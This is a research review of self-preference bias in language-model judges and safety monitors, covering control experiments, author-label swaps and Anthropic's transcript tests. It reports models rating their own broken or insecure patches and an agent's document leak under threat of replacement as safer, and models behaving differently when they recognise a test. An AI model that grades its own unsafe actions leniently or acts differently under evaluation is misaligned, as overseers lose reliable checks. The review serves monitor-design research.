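*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* applies the control used on GPT-4's summaries to more judges and tasks. The control replaces the judge's own bad answer with another model's bad answer. If the judge picks its own bad answer over a better one 50% of the time and the other model's bad answer 45% of the time, only the five-point difference counts as self-preference.

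The researchers applied this control to data from four earlier experiments: the news summaries, Mahbub and Feng's rewritten answers, Chen and colleagues' checkable questions, and *Beyond the Surface*. For *Beyond the Surface*, the table shows the Qwen2.5 judges' results against Llama-3.1-70B.

| Judge | Chance of picking its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
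| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.8% | 3.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest judge was indeed choosing at random. With the control in place, the relationship between size and bias reverses. Larger judges make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes favour their own answers. Qwen2.5-32B wrongly picked its own answer about twice as often as it wrongly picked another model's.

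*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* found that measured self-preference fell by an average of 89.6% under the control, across 50 combinations of judge and dataset (all except the news summaries). Its introduction attributes this share to the judge's uncertainty, and its conclusion gives the part that exceeds the control as 10.4%. A statistically significant excess remains in 28 of 54 combinations. The abstract reports these as 51% of examples, "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass", which wrongly suggests that nearly 90% of the measured bias survives. The conference's lay summary says that true self-preference is absent from 89.6% of reported instances, which can't be right either if about half of the tests remain significant. Later papers that cite the study as explaining away almost 90% of the bias have read it correctly.

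The average still makes the judges look a little better than they are. Some of them preferred the other model's bad answer to their own, which counts as a reduction of more than 100% and offsets smaller reductions elsewhere. Capping every reduction at 100% lowers the average to about 85%.

More importantly, the average gives a three-billion-parameter model the same weight as a 72-billion one, and few developers would choose such a small model as a judge. The excess was often substantial for large models. Qwen2.5-72B's was 20 points on maths and 19 on MMLU, and Llama-3.3-70B's was 23 on MMLU. So most of the self-preference in earlier studies came from poor judging, but the strongest judges in these experiments did favour their own answers.

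Part of that excess could still come from correlated judgement, since a judge tends to agree with its own wrong answer but may not agree with a different wrong answer from another model. To test this, the researchers repeated the comparison using only answers that made the same mistake as the judge's. Qwen2.5-72B's average excess across maths, MMLU and programming fell from 13 points to 8, while Llama-3.3-70B's rose from 4 to 13. Most of the other judges had an excess near or below zero. This suggests that a few strong models favour their own text for some reason besides its conclusion, which could be style, familiarity or recognition.

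These findings don't make self-grading safe. The control keeps the judge the same and changes the author, which is the right way to test whether the judge is partial. But someone designing a safety check has to choose whether the author or another model should judge an output. When the author got a question wrong, a judge that would have got it right is likely to grade the answer more accurately, even if the author treats everyone's wrong answers alike.

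### Human ratings and a statistical model

Spiliopoulou and colleagues used human ratings as the reference. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families each answered 596 requests, for a total of 5,364 answers. Three trained annotators rated each answer on six qualities, such as completeness and factual correctness, and the same nine models rated the answers using the same rubric. The researchers then fitted the regression described earlier, in which γ is the extra score a judge gives its own answers.

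GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had positive values of γ. Two older Claude models had values close to zero, and Llama 3 8B had a clearly negative value, meaning it marked its own answers down. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured other models from their own families. Nearly all the judges' average scores were between 0.90 and 1.0 on a scale from 0 to 1, so even a small bonus could change the models' ranking.

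Noise in the human ratings could produce some of this pattern. The regression can only allow for differences in quality that the ratings pick up. When ratings are noisy, it underestimates the slope β, and part of any real difference in quality ends up in γ. If r is the reliability of the human scores (the share of their variation that reflects real quality), the false bonus is roughly

$$(1 - r)\,\beta\,(Q_{\text{own}} - Q_{\text{others}})$$

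where Q is true quality. The annotators' agreement was only 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If that is the reliability of one annotator, the average of three has a reliability of about 0.54, and nearly half of a real difference in quality could pass for self-preference. Good writers would then look biased towards themselves and poor writers against themselves. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B fit that description, although GPT-3.5 Turbo doesn't. The agreement figure may be too pessimistic, since all three annotators gave the same score 81% of the time, and measures of this kind come out low when most scores are alike.

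Pooling the six qualities also hides some variation. The researchers note that a judge's bias may differ from one quality to another, citing Llama 3 8B as an example. A newer framework, *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026), estimates models' performance and their judges' biases together, and can simulate how agreement would change without those biases. Its demonstrations use simulated examples, so they do not measure how large the biases are in real judges.

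### Marking one criterion at a time

Many newer benchmarks break a grade into yes-or-no criteria. A judge that only has to decide whether an answer contains a comma, or tells the patient to see a doctor, would seem to have little room for favouritism. Pombal and colleagues tested this with twelve judges. They first took the criteria that an answer had failed and counted how often the judge marked them as met. Their measure is a ratio:

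$$\text{Ratio} = \frac{\text{share of its own failed criteria that the judge passes}}{\text{average share for models from other families}}$$

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Most ratios were slightly above 1 on IFEval, a set of instructions that a program can verify, such as "no commas". Some were very large on LiveCodeBench, where the judge had to say whether a program would pass a given test.

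| Judge on LiveCodeBench | Passes its own failed tests | Passes other families' failed tests | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.8 |

GPT-5's ratio is high mainly because it was very good at finding other models' bugs. Llama 4 Maverick has a ratio close to 1, yet it missed twice as many of its own failures as GPT-5 did. Qwen3-235B missed very few of its own failures, but its verdicts were only 65% accurate overall, so it must have rejected a lot of working code. Although the ratio measures partiality well, it is a poor way to decide which model to trust with its own work.

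GPT-5's remaining bugs may be harder to spot than other models' bugs, which would explain some of its ratio but not most of it. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how well all twelve judges had graded them, GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three groups that contained most of its failures. When they compared GPT-5 with one rival at a time, on tests that both had failed, it was still 5 to 12 times as likely to pass its own program.

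These controls do not rule out a repeated mistake, like the beehives in Gemini's caption, because another model's program may fail the same test for a reason that GPT-5 can detect. GPT-5 also marked failed tests as passed about 12 times as often for GPT-oss-120B, a related model, as for unrelated models. Either family bias or shared programming habits could explain this difference. Whatever the cause, GPT-5 marked more than a third of its own failed tests as passed, even though the criteria were entirely objective.

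The researchers then used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by people. Some criteria are factual and others concern tone or judgement. HealthBench has no answer key, so the researchers used the majority vote of five large judges, one from each model family, as the reference. They calculated how far each judge's scores for each model were above or below the reference, then subtracted that judge's average deviation to remove general leniency. Gemma-3-4B overrated itself by 10.9 points out of 100 and GPT-5 by 4.6.

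GPT-5's figure is smaller than Gemma-3-4B's but more convincing. Several judges from other families also overrated Gemma-3-4B, by three to five points, so perhaps a third or more of its 10.9 points is unrelated to self-preference. Weak judges tend to give good and bad answers similar scores, which helps poor models and hurts good ones, and subtracting an average does not correct for that. GPT-5 was the best model by the reference scores, and nine of the other eleven judges underrated it, but it gave itself a bonus. Five of the other judges slightly underrated themselves, so self-preference on HealthBench is far from universal.

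A reference that includes models from the judge's own family also hides some of the bias. When the researchers removed each judge's family from the vote, GPT-oss-120B's ratio on HealthBench rose from 1.00 to 1.26 and GPT-5's from 1.54 to 1.67. Removing those models may not be enough. On LiveCodeBench tests that every model had failed, the five large judges agreed with one another more often than chance predicts. The correct verdict there is always "failed", so the extra agreement must come from shared mistakes.

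### Which criteria raise the bias

Pombal and colleagues fitted a regression to 211,872 HealthBench verdicts to find out where judges favour themselves most. The regression estimates how much each feature of a criterion raises the odds of an overly generous verdict on the judge's own answer, beyond any effect the feature has on verdicts about other models' answers. An odds ratio of 2 means the feature doubles those odds.

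| Feature of the criterion | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Theme: communication | 6.5 | 1.1 to 38 |
| Theme: emergency referrals | 2.2 | 1.2 to 3.9 |
| Theme: global health | 2.1 | 1.1 to 4.1 |
| Theme: complex responses | 1.5 | 1.1 to 2.0 |
| Describes a fault rather than a merit | 1.08 | 1.01 to 1.16 |

Neither the length of the criterion nor whether it concerned completeness, following instructions or communication quality instead of accuracy made a clear difference. The communication theme in the table is separate from communication quality as a criterion, because it describes the kind of conversation. It is odd that the theme has a large estimated effect and the criterion has none, but the theme's interval is so wide that its estimate of 6.5 is weak evidence. The estimates also come from an approximate method that tends to make intervals too narrow, so the effects whose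 intervals start just above 1 are uncertain.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

Chen and colleagues had some of their judges reason step by step before giving a verdict. On the maths problems, this cut the harmful rate from 57% to 19% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 34% to 21% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 71% to 56% for Qwen2.5-32B. Models trained to reason at length mostly had even lower rates, but the comparison is less direct because they were judging a different set of answers, their own. The gains were smaller on MMLU, probably because working through a problem again exposes a slip in arithmetic more often than a false belief about a fact.

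*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* describes the benefit of reasoning as inconsistent once the control is in place. Qwen2.5-14B's excess on maths was 18 points with reasoning and −3 without it, but on MMLU the excess was lower with reasoning for all five judges tested. When Pombal and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of two judges on IFEval, GPT-5's ratio hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 84% at its default setting to 92% at low effort, but its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.56.

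These findings measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Suppose reasoning cuts the share of failures that a judge misses from 40% to 10% for other models' work, and from 40% to 16% for its own. The judge used to miss both at the same rate, and now misses its own failures 1.6 times as often as other models'. It has become more partial, but it also catches far more of its own failures than before. The partiality may matter more when ranking models, but the fall from 40% to 16% matters more in a safety check, provided that the judge does not start rejecting good outputs as well.

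### From medical criteria to criteria for harm

Like some HealthBench items, a harm criterion usually describes a fault, such as giving usable instructions for a weapon, and the judge has to decide whether the output has it. Self-preference was only slightly higher on HealthBench items that describe a fault, so the negative wording of harm criteria is probably a minor concern. The estimated effect was larger for items about emergency referrals, which are a closer parallel because the judge must decide whether an answer took a danger seriously enough. On IFEval, leaving out the criteria on which judges disagreed most reduced self-preference. If harm criteria behave the same way, the bias should be strongest on borderline outputs, where careful people also disagree.

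Making the criteria more objective would only partly help. The largest ratios in these experiments came from programming tests that had a definite right answer, but one the judge could not easily work out by reading. Some questions about harm also have factual answers that are hard to judge by reading, such as whether a set of chemical instructions would work. A model that got the chemistry wrong when writing may get it wrong again when grading, and might then pass a dangerous answer or block a useless one.

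A model that has written a borderline answer may already have treated the request as acceptable. If it does the same when grading, it will pass the answer, just as Qwen2.5-72B usually stood by its wrong answers in maths. This is an extrapolation, because none of these studies asked a judge to rate the harm in its own output. Such a study would need reference ratings for harm, which are far less settled than an answer key because the people and models who could supply them disagree with each other.

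## Experiments that change only the stated author

Reference ratings for harm are hard to get, but an experiment can do without them by showing a judge the same text twice, once as its own and once as another model's. Both versions have the same reference score R, so it drops out of the formula for B:

$$B = J_{\text{labelled own}} - J_{\text{labelled other}}$$

Quality, style and predictability cannot explain a difference between the labels, because the text is the same under both. But a judge that favours its own writing because it is familiar, or because it repeats a mistake when grading that it made while writing, will do so under both labels, and its B will be zero. A judge that calls everything safe will also have a B of zero. A label experiment therefore measures only how a judge responds to a statement about authorship, and a low result doesn't rule out other sources of self-preference.

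In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues swapped the names on GPT-4's one-sentence summaries, and GPT-4's preference reversed. Those names could also bring the models' reputations into the judgment, so the reversal may not reflect self-preference alone. Chae and colleagues removed both the names and the prose.

### Story elements instead of prose

The experiment started with a pool of 200 ready-made sentences, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style for a story. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each picked 20 sentences as the most useful for a single story, and repeated this 30 times. The same ten models then judged all 300 selections without labels, scoring them from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence (whether the elements can share one story), "dimensionality" (whether the elements depend on one another for their meaning) and "tellability"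 (whether the story has a point worth telling). Each judge scored every selection three times, for a total of 9,000 evaluations.

Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' selections. The gap was largest for Kimi K2.6, at 4.88 against 3.79. Two judges clearly marked themselves down, Grok 4.3 by 0.67 points and a small Qwen model by 0.90. But nearly every judge rated Kimi's selections highly, so Kimi may simply have chosen well. To allow for this, the researchers fitted a regression:

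$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_S\,\text{self} + u_{\text{judge}} + v_{\text{selector}} + w_{\text{selection}} + \varepsilon$$

Here β₀ is the overall average, and "self" is 1 when a judge scores its own selection and 0 otherwise. The term u adjusts for how severe each judge is, v for how good each model's selections generally are, and w for the quality of the particular selection, which appears in the data many times. ε is the remaining variation. The coefficient β_S is the extra score that judges give their own selections, much like γ in the regression by Spiliopoulou and colleagues.

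With all ten judges, β_S was 0.18. Two of them, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, hardly distinguished between selections, putting at least 81% of their ratings on two adjacent scores for every criterion. Without those two, β_S fell to 0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06. The only effect left was on originality, where judges marked their own selections down by 0.13.

Leaving out the two judges is reasonable, because a judge that gives everything a 6 will seem to overrate any model that the other judges rate poorly, and that may include itself. But the result depends on the exclusion. When the researchers fitted a version that kept all ten judges and let the size of the self-effect differ between them, the average was again 0.18, but its interval ran from −0.08 to 0.44, and the effect varied between judges with a standard deviation of 0.41. The judges therefore showed no clear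 self-preference on average, but some may well have favoured or disfavoured themselves.

Chae and colleagues also take the blind result as evidence against the familiarity explanation, since a judge's own selections should be most familiar to it. This test is weak because a shuffled list of ready-made sentences is probably about equally predictable to a model no matter who picked them.

The models also differed in how consistent their choices were. Two selections by GPT-5.5 typically shared 11 or 12 of their 20 sentences, while two by Mistral Large 3 shared fewer than three, and chance would give two. A simple classifier that compared each selection with the most similar ones identified the model behind all 30 of GPT-5.5's selections but only three of Mistral's. Mistral's choices hardly followed a consistent pattern that it could have favoured as a judge. The inconsistency also weakens the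 blind result as evidence against correlated judgement.

### The same selection under two labels

For the second experiment, Chae and colleagues gave each judge 40 pairs of selections. Each pair contained one of the judge's own selections and one by another model, and the judge had scored the two almost equally in the blind test. The judge then rated each selection on its own, once with a prompt calling it "your own selection" and once with a prompt attributing it to "another language model". Half of the labels were therefore false. These are the average scores over 4,800 evaluations:

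| Who really made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The regression for this experiment separates the label from the true source:

$$\text{score} = \beta_0 + \beta_L\,\text{label} + \beta_A\,\text{actual} + \beta_{LA}(\text{label} \times \text{actual}) + u_{\text{judge}} + w_{\text{selection}} + \varepsilon$$

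"Label" is 1 if the prompt calls the selection the judge's own, and "actual" is 1 if it is the judge's own. The table gives a baseline of 4.48 for another model's selection, correctly labeled. Relative to that baseline, labeling the other model's selection as the judge's own adds β_L = 0.43, and labeling the judge's own selection as another model's adds β_A = 0.02. The interaction, β_LA = −0.01, is the additional change when the judge's own selection is correctly labeled.

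The small β_A doesn't show much, because the researchers had matched the pairs on the judge's own earlier scores. The interaction is more informative, because a false self-label raised scores as much as a true one. Judges therefore showed no sign of checking the label against the selection.

The gap between labels was 0.57 for dimensionality and 0.53 for originality, but 0.32 for tellability and 0.29 for coherence. It also varied between judges. The next table shows how far each judge's average moved from its blind score.

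| Judge | Self-label | Other-label | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | +0.13 | −0.52 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 | 0.62 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 | 0.34 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
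| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.19 |

All ten judges scored selections higher under the self-label. If labels had no effect and each judge were equally likely to lean either way, all ten would do so about once in a thousand times, so the direction of the effect is fairly clear.

Averaged over the judges, labelling an output as the judge's own raised its score by 0.15, and labelling it as another model's lowered it by 0.28. Most of the gap is therefore a penalty on other models' work. This matters for a safety check, because judging other models more harshly does not let the judge's own harmful outputs through. By these figures, Claude Opus 4.7 would be more lenient with its own work than with unlabelled work, but GPT-5.5 would not.

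This split is less certain than the gap itself. Unlike the blind prompt, the self-labelled prompt also included the detail that the selector had picked the elements as most useful for one story. This detail could have moved scores regardless of the label, and Llama 4 Maverick's scores did fall under both labels.

It is also unclear whether the judges were responding to the difference between self and other. Part of the penalty might be for machine authorship, since the label "another language model" indicates that a machine made the selection. Chae and colleagues cite earlier work in which judges favoured text attributed to an expert over text attributed to a person, and both over text attributed to a language model. Adding a third label, such as "a human editor", would help to test this explanation.

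The researchers repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals, after another model had rewritten them all in one style. Labelling a proposal as the judge's own work raised its overall score by 0.20 on a scale from 1 to 10, novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21. It had no clear effect on expected effectiveness and lowered feasibility by 0.12. The effect extends to ordinary prose but is smaller there, and its direction depends on the criterion. Feasibility, on which judges were slightly harder on their own work, is arguably more like a safety criterion than excitement is, because judging it means considering what could go wrong.

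### Unsafe behaviour attributed to Claude

Anthropic runs the label experiment closest to judging harm. The company uses Claude models to review transcripts of other Claude models' behaviour during safety testing, and wants to know whether the reviewers are more lenient towards other Claude models. It publishes the results in system cards, the documents that accompany its new models.

The Claude Mythos Preview card reports a test in which models judged transcripts of an AI agent at work. In some transcripts, the agent did something unacceptable, such as misleading the user or giving itself more permissions. The prompt named either Claude or another frontier model as the author, and the judge scored how safe the behaviour was on a ten-point scale. A small, weaker model that was not among the judges had actually produced the transcripts. No judge could therefore recognise its own work, so the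 test measures only the effect of the stated author.

| Judge | Extra leniency when the prompt names Claude as author |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Measurable, especially after a reminder that the judge is Claude |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Less than 0.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Noticeable in three of four versions of the prompt |
| Mythos Preview (earlier version) | Less than 0.1 points, not significant |
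| Claude Opus 4.7 | A tendency to favour Claude |
| Claude Mythos 5 | No significant bias |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.1 points, a clear bias |

The result for Mythos 5 comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of June, and the result for Mythos 5.1 from the *System Card* (2026) of September. Both also mention the tendency in Opus 4.7. The May *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 includes the test too. That model presumably showed no clear bias, since Mythos 5.1 was the first model after Opus 4.7 to show one. The July *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 has no section on self-preference.

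Anthropic calls the bias in Mythos 5.1 clear because it is distinguishable from zero, but at 0.1 points it may be no larger than the bias in Opus 4.5, which Anthropic called very marginal. The difference between "less than 0.1, not significant" and "0.1, clear" could easily be noise. The results support the modest conclusion that recent Claude models respond only slightly to Claude's name on a transcript, and that newer models are not reliably free of the effect.

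How much an average shift of 0.1 matters depends on how it is distributed across transcripts. Suppose the judge gives whole-number scores and one transcript in ten moves up by a point. If a tenth of all transcripts sit just below the passing score, about one verdict in a hundred changes. The same average could come from one transcript in fifty moving up by five points, and most of those might go from failing to passing. For a safety check, the share of verdicts that change would be more useful than the average shift.

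The test has no condition without a label, so it cannot show whether a judge is lenient towards Claude or severe towards other developers' models. In the story-element experiment, Opus 4.7 raised scores under the self-label and left them almost unchanged under the other-label. This hints at leniency, the more worrying pattern, but rating stories is very different from rating unsafe actions.

A judge might also behave better because the situation looks like a test. Anthropic reports significant rates of evaluation awareness in Mythos 5, meaning that the model shows signs of treating a situation as a test. These signs do not always appear in its written reasoning. A prompt that names the author of an obviously bad transcript is fairly easy to recognise as a test of favouritism.

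### When a model does not know its own name

A label that says "Claude" can produce self-preference only if the judge treats Claude as itself. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) found that models don't always treat their own names as referring to themselves. The researchers gave models two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and asked them to put one next to each word in a list of good and bad words. On the public websites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured their own names in 87% to 98% of answers, where 50% would mean no preference.

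The preference vanished when the researchers reached GPT-4o through its API, the interface for software developers (51% against Claude and 53% against Gemini). On the website, a hidden instruction apparently tells the model that it is ChatGPT, and the API version had no such instruction. Adding a line that said it was ChatGPT brought the preference back, to 91% and 94%. A line saying that it was Gemini reversed the preference almost completely, with only 0.2% of answers favouring GPT. Even an invented model called Kingo got the same advantage when the prompt told the model under test that it was Kingo.

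Gemini 2.0 Flash switched its preference when the prompt called it Claude, but showed no clear preference when the prompt called it GPT. Preferences for the companies behind the models also followed the assigned identity, as did preferences for their chief executives, though less consistently.

These effects are far larger than those in grading experiments, but much of the difference comes from the task. Nothing in a list of words makes one name a better answer than the other, so the assigned identity is almost the only thing the model has to go on. A model that follows the instruction "you are Gemini" may also just be playing the part. Lehr and colleagues also report self-preference in more practical tasks, including evaluations of job candidates, security software and medical chatbots.

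The result helps explain why Haiku 4.5 favoured Claude more after being reminded that it was Claude. It also means a label experiment run through an API may underestimate the same model's bias inside a product, where the instructions usually state its name. *The Quiet Bundling* describes experiments on Claude Opus 4.6 inside Claude Code and GPT-5.3 inside Codex. The models act as code reviewers, as programmers choosing a software kit and as designers of an evaluation system, and the experiments vary how the prompt frames the task. With 25 to 30 tasks and five repetitions of each, a percentage from one condition has a margin of error of at least eight points, so the design is better at detecting large effects than small ones.

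A stated author's reputation can also affect scores. Chae and colleagues describe an experiment by Saraf and colleagues (2025) in which three commercial models judged blog posts under true and false labels. The name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them, so Claude seemed to favour itself and Gemini to undervalue itself. Anthropic's test could have the same problem, since Claude's reputation for safety might make a judge more lenient. Having other developers' models judge the same transcripts would show how much of the effect comes from reputation.

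### Choosing between equal options

Bloom (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source tool that takes a description of a behaviour, uses a language model to invent situations that might provoke it, runs them with the model under test and scores the results. In its suite for self-preferential bias, the model under test has to act as a neutral judge between options of similar quality, one of which carries the model's name. For example, it may have to pick the best of several abstracts for a research paper. Claude Opus 4.1 scores each response from 1 to 10 for bias, and the main measure is the share of responses that score 7 or more.

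The suite therefore measures how often a model openly favours itself, not how much a label changes a score. It is also less controlled than a label swap, because Bloom writes new scenarios each time and cannot guarantee that only one word differs between two conditions. In a separate comparison of four Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 showed the least bias, which matched an earlier ranking by Anthropic. Opus 4.1 was both the judge and one of the four models, so it scored its own bias as well as that of the others. However, its scores agreed well with human scores on 40 transcripts covering various behaviours, with a rank correlation of 0.86.

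Gupta and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 showed less bias when it reasoned for longer. It more often pointed out the conflict of interest and declined to judge its own option, rather than spreading its choices more evenly. This is sensible if a person or another model can take over, but an automatic check with only one judge would be left without a verdict.

### Why labels move some judges more than others

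The effects in these experiments range from almost total reversal to nearly nothing. In code review, Khullar and colleagues found that explicit labels hardly mattered. One simple way to make sense of the range is to treat a score as a mixture of what the text shows and what the judge expects from the stated author:

$$\text{score} = w\,t + (1 - w)\,a$$

Here t is the score the text would get on its own evidence, a is the score the judge expects from that author, and w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the text. The gap between the two labels is then

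$$B = (1 - w)(a_{\text{own}} - a_{\text{other}})$$

If a judge expects its own work to be two points better, B is 0.4 when w is 0.8, and 0.1 when w is 0.95.

On this account, labels matter most when the text gives a judge little to go on. The word lists of Lehr and colleagues give a judge nothing to go on, and a one-sentence summary gives less than a longer one. GPT-4's preference reversed only on the short summaries. Among the story criteria, coherence had the smallest gap, perhaps because a judge can check for contradictions, while originality is largely a matter of taste. A transcript in which an agent plainly misleads its user leaves even less room for a label to affect the judgment.

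The second factor is the difference in expectations. It is zero for a judge that does not connect the label with itself, as with GPT-4o through the API. It can also be negative, which would explain the lower feasibility scores if models expect their own proposals to be ambitious but impractical. Differences in expectations may also explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro had twice the gap of Claude Opus 4.7. A difference in w would explain it equally well, and the selections may also have contributed, since each judge rated a different set. To separate these explanations, researchers could ask each judge what score it expects from its own work and from another model's, then give every judge the same selections to rate.

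Longer reasoning does not remove the effect, though it might be expected to raise w. Chae and colleagues set reasoning effort to high for every judge that allowed it, and all ten judges still scored selections higher under the self-label.

If this account is right, the label should matter most for borderline outputs, where the text doesn't clearly determine the verdict. Anthropic's published averages could hide this pattern, because a shift of 0.1 over all transcripts might combine almost no change in flagrant cases with a much larger change in borderline ones. Separate results for the transcripts on which human reviewers disagree would show whether the pattern exists.

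## Experiments that place the same action in the model's own turn

Khullar and colleagues tested for self-attribution bias by moving the same action from the user's turn in a conversation to the model's own turn. Their study provides the most direct evidence on risk ratings because many of the actions were harmful and the same model rated each action in both positions.

### Three formats for one question

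In a fresh context, the user shows the model the action, such as a patch (a proposed change to a program), and asks the model to rate it from 0 to 10. In the same-turn format, the user asks the model to produce the action and rate it in a single response. In the previous-turn format, the action is the model's last response, and the user then asks for a rating. A programmer who ends a coding session by asking the agent whether its change is safe is using the previous-turn format.

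The action in the model's turn was either the judge's own (on-policy) or one the researchers inserted from another source (off-policy).

| Setting | What the judge rated | Source of the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Code correctness | Patches for real software issues | The judge and other models |
| Code risk | Patches with security flaws | The judge and other models |
| Email agent | Leaks of confidential documents by an agent facing replacement | The judge |
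| Computer use | 200 scenarios, half of them phishing or scam emails | The researchers |
| Questions and dilemmas | Essays, short stories and multiple-choice answers | Mixed |

The software issues came from SWE-bench, a benchmark whose tests check whether a patch works. The researchers kept issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, so wrong patches would be common. To get patches with security flaws, they planted misleading comments in the software and kept only cases where the model followed them.

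The paper reports ten models but lists eleven: three Claude models up to Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o, three sizes of GPT-5 and two open GPT-OSS models. All date from 2024 or 2025, so current models may behave differently.

### How the ratings changed

To measure how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones, the researchers used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch scores higher than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting as half:

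$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{working}} > s_{\text{broken}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{working}} = s_{\text{broken}})$$

Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. When a model rated its own patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. The judge therefore ranked a pair of patches in the wrong order about 1% of the time in a fresh context and 11% of the time in the same turn.

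Scores rose more for broken patches than for working ones, perhaps partly because working patches already scored near the top of the scale. This is worse for a safety check than general leniency, because no change of threshold can undo it. General leniency leaves the AUROC unchanged, and a developer could correct for it by moving the threshold.

A rough calculation shows how much the difference could matter. Suppose the scores of working and broken patches follow bell curves with the same spread, and the developer sets the threshold so that the check rejects 5% of working patches. The check then passes 5% of broken patches at an AUROC of 0.99, 37% at 0.92, and 46% at 0.89. Real ratings are whole numbers that tend to cluster, so these miss rates are only illustrative.

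The 0.99 in a fresh context is surprisingly high for a judge that only reads the code. In experiments by Pombal and colleagues, GPT-5 passed 38% of its own failed tests with no cue about authorship. A fresh context may therefore be less reliable on other programming tasks.

Models also rated their own insecure patches as less risky when the patch was in their own turn. In one setting, they were five times as likely to approve such a patch as in a fresh context.

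Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 for risk in a fresh context and 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals like this were rare, but they were 5 to 10 times as common as reversals in the other direction. Random variation would produce both kinds equally often, so the imbalance is good evidence of a real effect.

In the computer-use tests, the researchers left out cases in which a model denied having taken the harmful action or replaced it with a safer one. A model that disowns an action would probably also rate it as dangerous, so leaving out these cases may have made the average shift somewhat too large.

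Khullar and colleagues also varied how long Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the risk of code, and found no consistent improvement. Longer reasoning had helped judges on maths problems, but it may help less with risk ratings because there is no calculation to redo.

Changing only the stated author while the patch stayed in the user's message had little effect. A model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other, which is close to the effect of labels on story selections. Moving the patch into the model's own turn shifted the ratings much more.

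### Why a fixed test set hides the effect

Developers often test a monitor (a model that checks an agent's actions) on a fixed set of actions taken by people or other models, because they can label the set once and reuse it. Khullar and colleagues had models rate their own patches and each other's, and found that the shift in ratings occurred mostly when a model rated its own.

A developer who compared the formats on a fixed set would therefore see little difference. The follow-up question costs less to run, so the developer might choose it and set a threshold from the test results. In use, the monitor would rate its own model's actions, its scores would shift towards "safe", and it would miss more unsafe actions than the developer expected from the test.

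Comparing a model's own actions with other models' also helps to rule out the wording of the prompt as the cause. The effect specific to the model's own work is a difference between two shifts:

$$D = (J_{\text{model's turn}} - J_{\text{fresh}})_{\text{own action}} - (J_{\text{model's turn}} - J_{\text{fresh}})_{\text{other's action}}$$

Suppose moving a patch into the model's turn raises its correctness score by 1.5 points if the judge wrote it and by 0.3 if another model did. Then D, the difference between the two increases, is 1.2. If the follow-up question simply raised both scores equally, D would be zero.

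In the paper's most quoted comparison, the off-policy AUROC was 0.99 even with the patch in the model's turn, against 0.89 and 0.92 on-policy. But according to the caption of the corresponding figure, the off-policy judge was Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's code, while the on-policy judge was GPT-5 rating its own. Some of the difference could therefore come from the change of judge. The grids that cover many pairs of models are better evidence, and they show the same pattern.

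Planted errors may also hide the effect. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs and documents that a model, apparently Claude Opus 4.6, had written. The same model then reviewed the work, either in the original session or in a new one. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real, was 27.1% in the original session and 28.6% in the new one, and the difference was not significant. If the bias is strongest for a model's own mistakes, it should be weak for planted ones. The result is only weak support for this explanation, because Song had to discard one run whose records might not be real model output, and only the reviewer in the original session could see the request.

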